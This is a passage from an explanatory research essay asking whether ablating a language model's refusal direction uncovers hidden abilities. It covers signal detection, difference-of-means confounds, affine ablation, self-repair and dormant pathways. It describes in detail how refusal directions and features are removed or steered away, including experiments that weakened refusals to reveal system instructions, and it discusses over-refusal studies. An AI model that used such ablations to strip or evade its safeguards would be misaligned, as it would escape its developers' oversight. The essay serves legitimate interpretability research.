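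The researchers had predicted this result. *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?* tests a theory that the frontal cortex narrows the set of responses a person considers for a task. A person who loses this narrowing will consider odd moves sooner, which helps with puzzles that need one. The result fits the theory well, but it can be described in two ways. The damage may have released an ability to solve such puzzles, an ability that 43% of the healthy people showed anyway. Or it may have made the patients less selective in general, in which case they should do worse wherever the usual moves are right. The score on the hardest puzzles is consistent with both descriptions.

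### Five explanations of a higher score

When damage raises a score, it may have stopped something from suppressing an intact ability. It may also have made the responder more likely to say yes, changed a general disposition, provided a different way to reach the answer, or affected the scoring without affecting the ability. Each explanation predicts a different set of other changes.

If the damage released an intact ability, there should be signs of that ability in the undamaged system. These might have appeared before the suppression began, or might appear under a gentler treatment, as they did in the trained cats. The gain should also be largest on tasks that depend on the suppressed part. If the cats had also turned more quickly towards sounds and touches after the second lesion, that would have suggested a more general change.

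A change of disposition should instead affect many tasks at once and lower scores wherever the new disposition is unhelpful. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues studied patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a dollar or invest it. According to the trade newspaper Investment Executive, a coin toss decided whether an investor lost the dollar or received $2.50. An invested dollar therefore returned $1.25 on average, so it was best to invest every time.

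According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), the patients invested in 84% of the rounds and earned $25.70 on average, while healthy players invested in 58% and earned $22.80. Patients with damage elsewhere in the brain behaved much like the healthy players, so brain damage in general doesn't explain the difference.

The patients had not become better at judging investments, since nobody can predict a fair coin. Someone who invests in 58% of 20 rounds can expect 11.6 × $1.25 + 8.4 × $1 = $22.90, almost exactly what the healthy players earned. Someone who invests in 84%, as the patients did, can expect $24.20, and the additional $1.50 they earned was presumably luck. If a winning toss had paid only $1.50, an invested dollar would have been worth 75 cents on average, and the patients could have expected to earn less than the healthy players ($15.80 versus $17.10) because they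 invested more often.

A new route is a way of doing the task that the intact system didn't use. If the damaged system uses a new route, it should work differently even when it gets the same answers, for example by making other kinds of mistakes or depending on other parts. Researchers should also find no trace of the route in the intact system.

Some new routes depend on learning. Sajid and colleagues simulated a model that hears words and repeats them. Undamaged, it was right 95% of the time over 100 trials. A first lesion made it less certain which word it had heard and reduced its accuracy to 62%. On the twentieth trial, some copies of the damaged model received a second lesion, which weakened their predictions from one moment to the next. A severe second lesion reduced accuracy to 34%, but a mild one raised it to 84.5%, because the model was less sure of its expectations and learned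 more from experience.

The second lesion helped here by making the model relearn, so the improvement took many trials. Directional ablation can't help in this way unless someone trains the model afterwards. It could still help by opening a route immediately, as in Gregory's modified radio.

If a gain is a scoring artefact, it should disappear when researchers score the same responses in another way. For instance, if a model gains marks only by refusing fewer exam questions, the gain disappears when researchers score only the questions it attempted. Measures of bias can also mislead, because the difference between two sides disappears whether the weaker side recovers or the stronger side becomes equally weak. In *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing*, silencing a frontal area on one side of the brain biased rodents towards one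 side of space, and silencing it on both sides removed the bias. Dakos and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by reporting accuracy separately for each side.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. Some people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, begin to make striking art. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* reports Miller and colleagues' proposal that the damage reduces inhibition of visual areas toward the back of the brain, which would be a release. But Miller's group also acknowledged that the patients make art compulsively and suggested that their loss of social inhibition may have helped. Making art compulsively would also give them a lot of practice. Better pictures could therefore come from a released ability, a changed disposition, new learning or all three.

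### Sensitivity and criterion

The remaining explanation, a greater readiness to say yes, is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose a listener has to say whether a faint tone was present. The hit rate is how often the listener says yes when there was a tone, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes when there wasn't. Someone who always says yes has a perfect hit rate even if they can't hear the tone.

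Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell signal from no signal, their sensitivity, from how readily they say yes, their criterion. It assumes that the listener's evidence for a tone varies randomly from trial to trial, following a bell curve, and that a tone moves the whole curve upwards. The listener says yes whenever the evidence passes some threshold. The standard measures are

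d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]/2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1.

To see why the formulas work, let the average evidence be 0 without a tone and d' with one, and let the threshold be t. The false alarm rate is the share of the no-tone curve above t, so its z is −t. The hit rate is the share of the tone curve above t, so its z is d' − t. Subtracting the false alarm z from the hit z gives d', whatever the threshold. The formula for c gives t − d'/2, which is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the two averages. The listener is reluctant to say yes when c is positive and says it readily when c is negative.

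Here is an invented example of a listener before and after a brain injury:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −[0 + (−1)]/2 = 0.5 |
| After | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | −[1 + 0]/2 = −0.5 |

The listener hears tones no better than before, because d' is still 1. Hits rose from 50% to 84% only because the listener became readier to report tones, so looking at hits alone would be misleading. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 16% while hits rose to 84%, d' would have doubled to 2.

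A more liberal criterion should therefore raise hits and false alarms together and leave d' unchanged. Because d' was already 1 before the injury, a researcher who counted false alarms could have found the listener's ability to detect tones then. One could still say the injury revealed a hidden ability, in the sense that the listener had been hearing tones without reporting them. The detection rates in the concept-injection experiment are hit rates, so they too need to be read alongside false alarm rates.

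If the two bell curves differ in width, moving the threshold alone can change d'. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so when false alarms are very rare, d' depends heavily on how researchers adjust for this and on how many trials they ran. A real rise in d' rules out a change in threshold alone, but it doesn't show that the damage uncovered an existing ability, because a new way of doing the task could raise d' just as much.

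## What exactly does the ablation remove?

Researchers know exactly which vector an ablation deletes, but they can't tell from its several thousand numbers what the model used it for. If the direction carries information about topic or danger as well as refusal, losing any of the three could explain a change in reasoning.

### What a difference of means picks up

The usual refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the means cancels only what is equally common in both sets, so the direction still includes differences in topic, tone and perceived harm.

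Suppose one entry of the residual stream tracks refusal and another tracks whether the text is about chemistry. The harmless requests average (0, 0), but the harmful ones average (4, 3) because more of them involve chemistry. Dividing the difference, (4, 3), by its length of 5 gives r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). For a harmless chemistry question with the activation (0, 5), the amount of r̂ is 0.6·5 = 3, so the ablation subtracts 3·(0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8) and leaves (−2.4, 3.2). The ablation has removed over a third of the chemistry signal on a question the model would not have refused, and has given the refusal entry an unusual negative value.

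Arditi and colleagues checked that deleting their direction changed little else. That check should exclude the most disruptive candidates, but it can't detect extra content that matters only for tasks it didn't cover.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured the problem in Qwen3-1.7B, using factual questions that the model either declined to answer or got wrong. Kazei computed the difference of means between these two groups and also trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell the groups apart question by question. The two methods gave directions 63° apart. The difference of means had absorbed information about the questions' topics and recency, which makes sense because all 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training data ended, while 156 of the 402 wrong answers concerned earlier events.

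These refusals came from a lack of knowledge, and Kazei did not test whether they share a direction with refusals of harmful requests. The result therefore shows how the method can go wrong, but not how much it does so for the direction people usually ablate.

Kazei also pushed the model's activations away from refusal on 30 questions the model had declined. At the strongest setting, the model answered 77% of them wrongly and still declined 17%, so it answered almost none correctly. Kazei concludes that suppressing refusal doesn't bring out latent knowledge. That is a fair description of the result, but the questions were about events after training, so the model had little knowledge to bring out.

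In a further experiment, using the direction to push wrong answers towards refusal made nearly all of them begin like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. Kazei got about the same proportion by making the model start with the usual opening words of a refusal, without editing its activations. In this model, the direction seems to control how an answer begins and little else.

### Is it refusal or perceived harm?

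Danger is the most obvious extra content in the usual direction, because the requests the model refuses are also the harmful ones. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests too, and this makes it possible to split the difference of means into two parts:

(harmful, refused) − (harmless, answered) = [(harmful, refused) − (harmless, refused)] + [(harmless, refused) − (harmless, answered)]

Each term is an average activation. The first bracket compares harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses. The second compares harmless requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. If the usual direction were purely about refusal, it should point nearly the same way as the second bracket.

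In Gemma-2-9B, the two directions are quite different. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared them using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and found a value of about 0.10. A comparison with a reference direction from a separate dataset gave 0.39, and estimates of the harmless-refusal direction varied more from sample to sample, so the exact value is uncertain, but both figures are well below 1.

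One remedy is to compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) does. This should cancel out much of the harmfulness, but some may remain, since the requests a model answers are probably milder or less obviously harmful than the ones it refuses.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system adds after it. At the end of the user's text, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model accepted were close to other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept the request.

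Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these differences had separate effects. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction can produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

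The first half of this result is more convincing than the second. A reader of the researchers' post about the work on the forum LessWrong asked whether a "No" here counted as a refusal. The researchers replied that it did, and that the direction may work by producing words of refusal, not necessarily a decision to decline. A direction that favours such words would produce "No" regardless of the model's judgement about harm, so the unchanged answer is weak evidence that this judgement stayed the same. The switch to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the two directions work differently.

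This work is also in tension with the Gemma result. If activations just before the reply group by refusal, harmless requests that the model refuses should lie well along the usual refusal direction. In Gemma, a cosine of 0.10 suggests that they hardly do. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that refused harmless requests lie among the answered ones. Zhao and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen models, so these activations may reflect harm and refusal to different degrees in different models.

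What the ablation removes matters for claims about the model's reasoning. If it removes part of how the model represents danger, the model's answers about risk, ethics or other people's intentions could change for reasons unrelated to refusal.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as those that are incomplete or ask for something the model can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories. Directions computed from different samples of prompts in the same category were almost identical, with average cosines of at least 0.95, while typical cosines between directions for different categories were only 0.4 to 0.6.

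The categories formed two clusters. One contained seven kinds of safety and content-policy refusal, such as refusals to help with crimes or write hate speech. The other contained four kinds of request that the model couldn't properly fulfil because they were unclear or assumed attributes it lacks, such as a body.

To test whether these clusters reflected differences in topic, the researchers labelled every prompt by subject. Each category covered many subjects, and the largest subject made up only 12% of the prompts. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, computed new directions from the rewritten prompts, and steered the model along these directions as it responded to 50 harmful requests. In the clearest case, the number of refusals that cited the model's own limitations rose from 6 to 26. Three other rewrites shifted the stated reasons by only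 4 to 7 responses, and two produced no shift towards the intended reason. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The subject labels make topic an unlikely explanation for the clusters, but the rewriting results are too mixed to establish what explains them instead.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B more closely: refusals of harmful requests, and refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. The directions for the two were about 75° apart. The researchers then ablated groups of features associated with each kind, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. This is a different lesion from deleting a direction, but it tests whether the two kinds of refusal can come apart:

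| | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses to reveal its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| "Harmful request" features ablated | 55% | 100% |
| "Own instructions" features ablated | 95% | 35% |

This is a double dissociation in its strong form, which damaging a single refusal mechanism by different amounts would not easily produce. Ablating random features had no such effect. However, the experiment used only about 20 prompts of each kind.

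The fall from 100% to 35% is also less dramatic than it looks. It comes from an automatic count of phrases typical of refusals, including soft ones. A language model judging the same kind of output separated formal refusals from deflections, which change the subject or reframe the question without openly refusing. Across 20 requests for the model's instructions, formal refusals fell from 13 to 8, deflections rose from 7 to 10, and only 2 responses were neither. Most of the lost refusals had become deflections, and the model disclosed little more than before. Deflection was less common for harmful requests, although it became more frequent when the researchers intervened in a late layer.

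An evaluator who counts only stock refusal phrases could conclude that the model has stopped refusing when it has mostly changed how it refuses. Such a model might also avoid answering an exam question, and a low score would then be weak evidence about its reasoning.

Another experiment by Khindkar and Povarova confirms that the usual direction affects the model's wording. When they added it to the model's activations on requests for its instructions, the model still refused, but its use of safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words or phrases per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16.

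### The case for a large common component

Refusals may still share a substantial common mechanism. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* argues that a single direction, shared across tasks, accounts for refusals of harmful requests. Deleting that direction removed most of these refusals in the paper's experiments. Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were more consistent across risk categories than harmfulness directions were.

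Even the 11-category study supports this view in part. Pushing the model along any of the 11 directions made it refuse more often, even when requests were harmless, and at high strength it refused nearly everything. The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals. Some made the model explain that it was only a program, and others made it object on moral grounds. But at moderate strengths the safety directions had more effect than the others, so the 11 directions are not fully interchangeable.

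A sparse autoencoder also showed considerable overlap between the categories. For each category, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused prompts from answered ones, and nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. Lists this long may include many features that barely distinguish the two, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

The cosines may also overstate how much the categories have in common. For ten of the categories, the researchers subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts, and directions that start from the same point tend to resemble each other. Suppose the averages for two categories and the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two are then 60° apart, giving a cosine of 0.5. Two categories could therefore have a typical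 cosine even if all they had in common was being unlike the harmless prompts.

The remaining category came from a test of excessive caution and had its own harmless prompts. Its direction had cosines of 0.39 to 0.72 with the other safety directions, but only −0.06 to 0.24 with the four in the other cluster. This suggests that safety refusals really share a component, and that refusals of unclear or impossible requests have less of it.

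The model's behaviour suggests more overlap than these cosines do. After the researchers ablated a safety direction in Gemma, the model still declined 34% to 45% of the unclear or impossible requests it had declined before. The ablation removed more than half of these refusals, but the rest must depend on something else.

Even refusals of harmful requests may involve several mechanisms. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found multiple directions that each influence refusal, including regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction does so. It also found that ablating the usual difference-of-means direction lowered scores on a truthfulness test, and that ablating a direction optimized to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged lowered them 40% less on average. At least some of the damage from the usual ablation therefore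 seems unnecessary for stopping refusals.

How much different refusals have in common probably also depends on how developers trained the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught refusal to three base models by three methods, using closely matched data. The methods produced different refusal directions, and in all three models, training on written reasoning about whether a request was safe produced the most distinctive one. Researchers therefore can't assume that a refusal direction carries the same things in one model as in another, and they need to check what it carries in the model they ablate.

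### How much of another direction is lost?

Suppose a later layer reads some direction t̂, of length 1, to do a reasoning task. If t̂ is at an angle θ to the refusal direction r̂, the part of t̂ that lies along r̂ has length cos θ. Ablation removes this part and leaves

t' = t̂ − (cos θ)r̂

By Pythagoras, the squared length of t' is 1 − cos²θ, so ablation removes a fraction cos²θ of the task direction's squared length. If the cosine is 0.3, the squared length falls by 9%, and the length falls only from 1 to about 0.95.

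Applying the formula to directions in Gemma-2-9B gives an idea of the range:

| Direction removed | Other direction | Cosine | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing hate speech | Refusing to help with crimes | 0.92 | 84% |
| Usual refusal direction | Khindkar and Povarova's harmful-request direction | 0.68 | 46% |
| General safety refusal | Refusing unsupported requests | 0.30 | 9% |
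| Usual refusal direction | Khindkar and Povarova's own-instructions direction | 0.24 | 6% |
| General safety refusal | Declining incomplete requests | 0.13 | 2% |

Khindkar and Povarova fitted their two directions to only 10 prompts per category, in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Sampling noise usually makes directions look less alike than they are, so the true overlaps may be larger.

A random direction removes far less. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between t̂ and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1 by Pythagoras, so their average is 1/d. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so it also removes 1/d of t̂'s squared length on average. With 3,584 dimensions that is about 0.03%, and a direction with a cosine of 0.3 removes more than 300 times as much.

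A random-direction control is a weak test of whether an effect comes from refusal. If ablating the refusal direction changes reasoning and ablating a random one doesn't, the refusal direction contains something that affects reasoning, but that could be topic, tone or perceived harm rather than refusal.

The formula describes only directions, so an overlap of 9% doesn't mean a test score 9% lower. It also doesn't give the size of the change in the layer's reading, which is cos θ times the amount of r̂ in the activation. A 9% overlap corresponds to a cosine of 0.3, so if that amount is 20, the reading changes by 6. Whether 6 is a small or large change depends on how much the reading normally varies.

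A cosine of 0 also doesn't guarantee that ablating one direction will leave the other intact. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the usual one, yet ablating one of the two weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute new activations from what remains after the ablation.

### Zero is not the harmless value

Projection sets an activation's component along r̂ to zero. Even if the direction carried only refusal, zero need not be the value at which refusal is absent, as Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*. Typical activations are often far from zero, and a model may have a positive component along r̂ even when it is answering normally.

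Suppose the amount of r̂ averages 2 on harmless requests and 5 on harmful ones. The refusal signal is then the excess over 2. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is what moves the starting point from 0 to 2. Marshall and colleagues therefore add a term to the projection, where m is the average activation on harmless requests:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀm)

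This sets the amount of r̂ to its harmless average:

| | Before | After plain ablation | After affine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless request | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Typical harmful request | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Plain ablation moves the harmful request past the harmless value. It also moves the harmless request by 2, two-thirds of the normal gap between harmful and harmless requests, although there was no refusal to remove. Reasoning tests consist almost entirely of harmless questions, so they would mostly measure this second change.

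The shift made one model's output incoherent. When Marshall and colleagues applied plain ablation to a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a summary of the text forward from token to token, the model produced a string of digits and word fragments. With the affine version, it wrote coherent text. They inspected the model's activations and found that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention there than in Llama 2.

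This is a single recurrent model, and transformers usually remain coherent under plain ablation, so zero must often be close enough to a normal value. But coherent text doesn't show that reasoning is unaffected. Some later work, such as *COSMIC* (2025), keeps a reference vector from harmless prompts alongside the refusal direction. Researchers can then run a reasoning test with plain ablation and with ablation that uses this reference. If a gain appears only with plain ablation, it depends on pushing the model below its ordinary harmless state, and the absence of refusals isn't enough to explain it.

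## How does the rest of the network react to the ablation?

An ablation changes the residual stream that every later layer reads, so a test score reflects both what researchers deleted and how the rest of the network reacted. After brain damage, other regions may take over the lost function (compensation) or fail because they lack their usual input (diaschisis). Transformers show close counterparts of both effects. An ablation can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, which matters most for claims about latent ability.

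Most of the evidence comes from experiments on attention heads, layers and single neurons. A refusal direction is a different target, so these experiments show what can happen after directional ablation, but not how often it does.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Each attention layer in the model is made up of separate units called heads, and the researchers found three "name mover" heads that copy this name to the end of the sentence.

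Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once to see how much the model depended on them. The gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The researchers picked out the eight most influential of the compensating heads and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the others had behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

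Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which trains a network to work without some of its parts by randomly switching them off. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer while the model was completing factual statements, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

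Some late MLP layers reacted too. They normally lower the score of the model's highest-scoring token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where both reactions were strongest, the two reactions restored about 70% of the lost logits.

### Measuring self-repair

Suppose a component adds 3.0 to the logit of the right answer. Researchers ablate it, later layers restore 2.1, and the logit falls by only 0.9. Anyone who looked only at the output would put the component's contribution at less than a third of its real size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the hidden part as

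self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct contribution)

which here is −0.9 − (−3.0) = 2.1. The same component could also produce other results:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What the later layers did |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | Nothing that affected the total |
| −0.9 | 2.1 | Made up part of the loss |
| +0.5 | 3.5 | Overcorrected |
| −4.0 | −1.0 | Got worse themselves |

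The 2.1 can arise in two ways. A backup head that was contributing nothing might start to contribute 2.1. Or a later neuron that was subtracting 2.1 in response to the component might stop doing so. In the second case, nothing has replaced the component, and its net contribution was always 0.9.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the later layers overcorrected, so the model did better without a head that had been helping it. So a higher score after an ablation doesn't show that the ablated part was lowering the score.

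Some self-repair comes from normalization. Before each layer reads the residual stream, and again before the model computes its logits, a normalization step divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If researchers delete the first entry, the vector becomes (0, 4), and dividing it by its new length, 4, gives (0, 1). Deleting the first entry therefore increases the normalized second entry by 25%.

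Removing the part of a vector along some direction can never make the vector longer, so when directional ablation shortens a vector, normalization scales up what remains. The increase is small when the removed part is small, about 0.5% if that part is a tenth as long as the whole vector. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average for the heads they studied, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

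### Is it really repair?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They then moved these neurons' values step by step from those for a true statement to those for a false version of it, or the reverse, rather than deleting the neurons. At each step they measured what later units contributed.

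Ahmad and colleagues found that the later units changed roughly in a straight line as the signal was reduced. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. An emergency backup should stay at rest until the signal is mostly gone and then switch on. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably: 16 passed the signal on, and 52 were "counterweights" that pushed harder against the signal the stronger it was. On this account, ablation only reduces opposition that was already at work in the intact model and recruits nothing new. The base versions of the models responded in the same way.

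This is good evidence that removing one thing from a transformer can release another. Here, though, the ablation released a counterbalance to one signal, which is much less than a hidden skill. The experiment also covered only one task with a one-word answer, so it is unclear whether long chains of reasoning behave similarly.

Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier 30%, because swapping a neuron's value doesn't always reduce the norm of the residual stream, as deletion usually does.

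Ahmad and colleagues' scale sets a signal's value to +1 in one condition and −1 in the other. Suppose, as before, that the amount of r̂ averages 5 on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones. If 5 counts as +1 and 2 as −1, the midpoint is 3.5. Plain ablation sets the amount of r̂ to zero, which is (0 − 3.5)/1.5, or about −2.3, on this scale. In the true-or-false experiment, the straight line held only between −1 and +1, and the response levelled off after the signal had fully reversed. The law therefore can't be used to predict the effect of such a large deletion precisely.

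Units of this kind are easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) returned to the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small and ranked heads by how much damage ablating each one did. It reports that in the intact model, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When it instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed, the figure was 94%. Researchers who want to know what produces a refusal-ablated model's answers therefore need to study the ablated model as well as the original.

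### When later layers fail

The case in the last row of the table, where the logit falls by more than the component contributed, is the counterpart of diaschisis. Rushing and Nanda call it "downstream breakage". Later layers may have lost information they needed. They may also have received an activation unlike any in training, perhaps one that no input could produce. Training did not optimize the model to handle such activations, so a layer can fail on them even though its own weights are intact.

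Ablation can hurt performance on a task even when the deleted part has nothing to do with that task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that setting an irrelevant component's output to zero can disturb later components that do matter, because they all share the residual stream. If a refusal-ablated model does worse at mathematics, the refusal direction may have played no part in the mathematics, and removing it may only have given later components input unlike what they normally receive.

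How often this happens depends on what researchers put in place of the deleted output:

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Everything the component wrote | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Mean ablation | The average over a set of reference inputs | Whatever varies across that set | The average itself may never occur |
| Resampling ablation | The output on a different input | Whatever was specific to the original input | It brings in unrelated information, so results are noisy |

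Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Suppose a component always outputs a value between 9 and 11, and a later unit subtracts 10 from that output. The result is normally between −1 and 1, but it becomes −10 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also prefers mean and resampling ablation, which keep activations closer to their usual range and preserve whatever is constant across the reference inputs.

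Comparing ablation methods can also help distinguish a component that supplies information from one whose activity is merely needed, as Otchy and colleagues did for brain regions in songbirds. If a skill fails under zero ablation but survives mean ablation, the component was probably supplying a steady level of activity and no essential information about the particular input.

Plain directional ablation is zero ablation of a single coordinate. The affine version that Marshall and colleagues proposed is mean ablation of the same coordinate, with the mean taken over harmless prompts. It should therefore cause less of this kind of damage on a reasoning test.

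But no replacement value is safe in every network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in image-recognition networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, perhaps because zero is a common value there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) chooses the constant that hurts performance least, so a poor choice can't explain the remaining loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

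Accurate behaviour doesn't prove the activations are normal, either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with edited ones for three common methods, including one that changes activations along a single difference of means. All three pushed activations away from the natural ones, even though the edited models behaved accurately.

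### Waking a dormant pathway

Unfamiliar activations can also make a model better at something. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that has three hidden units. An input x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third passes x to the output.

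Their intervention replaces the part of an activation along some direction with the corresponding part from another input. Consider the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the unread unit with the dormant one. For an input of 4, the units hold (4, 0, 4). Replacing the part along this direction with the part from an input of 10 changes them to (7, 3, 4), and the output becomes 2·3 + 4 = 10. An input of 10 would have produced the same output, but the unit that normally carries the signal still holds 4. The output changed because the intervention converted a difference in the unread unit into activity in the dormant unit.

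Deleting a direction from the same network can even increase the output when that direction wasn't suppressing anything. Projecting out (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the units from (4, 0, 4) to (2, 2, 4) and doubles the output from 4 to 8. This may look like releasing an ability, but the second unit is 0 on every input to the intact network, so there was no stronger signal to suppress.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They searched one MLP layer for a direction along which replacing the activation would shift the model towards the wrong name. The best direction reduced the gap between the two names' logits by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of it that doesn't affect anything after the layer. Replacing the layer's entire activation widened the gap by 8%. The layer's normal variation therefore doesn't shift the model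 towards the wrong name, and most of the direction's effect depended on a part that has no effect by itself.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such cases will be common but object to calling them illusions. They see these cases as ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and would treat well-supported examples as evidence of "latent causal structure". They also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak, because the intervention changed the model's prediction only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the logits by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the prediction on its own.

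Wu and colleagues also criticize the test, in which researchers remove the unread part of a direction and see whether the effect survives. They apply it to the three-unit network's third unit, which carries the signal. Changes to the second and third units can cancel out in the output, so part of even this direction counts as unread. They calculate that removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the test wrongly rejects a direction that carries the signal.

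The 20% arises because they don't rescale the remaining part to length 1, which a projection requires. With rescaling, the sound direction and the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 both keep their whole effect, so the test can't separate them in this network either way. The comparison with replacing the whole layer doesn't have this problem and is the stronger evidence about GPT-2 small.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov and colleagues, which keeps the word "illusion".

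For claims about latent ability, whether the route ever operates in the unmodified model matters more than its label. Backup name movers do operate there, since Rushing and Nanda report that they also copy names in other kinds of text. A dormant route is one that never operates in the unmodified model, and Makelov and colleagues could find effective directions even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. Training didn't produce the random weights, so a route through them can't be an ability that training created and something else then hid.

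Refusal directions are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely. Much of an MLP layer's activation can have no effect on the layer's output, but everything that reaches later layers at a given position passes through the residual stream. They found no direction there that leaves all later components unaffected. A residual-stream direction for the same task reduced the gap between the names by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's usual preference. Without the part that the name movers don't read, it still reduced the gap by 127.5%.

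This is reassuring but not conclusive. They checked a direction whose main readers were already known, and nobody has identified the equivalent components for most reasoning tasks. They also extend their warning to interventions that project a direction to zero, though their example is again an MLP layer. More recently, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even an edit no larger than the natural difference between two inputs can activate a dormant pathway. Keeping an ablation small therefore doesn't rule the problem out.

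### Where the brain analogy breaks down

A frozen model does not relearn, so it reacts the same way to the same input every time. Waiting therefore can't show whether a failure was only a temporary shock, as it could with Otchy and colleagues' finches, but slow recovery also can't hide the loss of a function.

Researchers can also repeat and reverse the intervention exactly. Unlike a neurologist studying a patient, they can hold later components at their original values while ablating an earlier one, which separates the direct effect of the ablation from the network's reaction. McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties as almost the opposite of those in most real-world causal research, because the researcher knows every connection and can read every value, but most of the parts have no obvious meaning.

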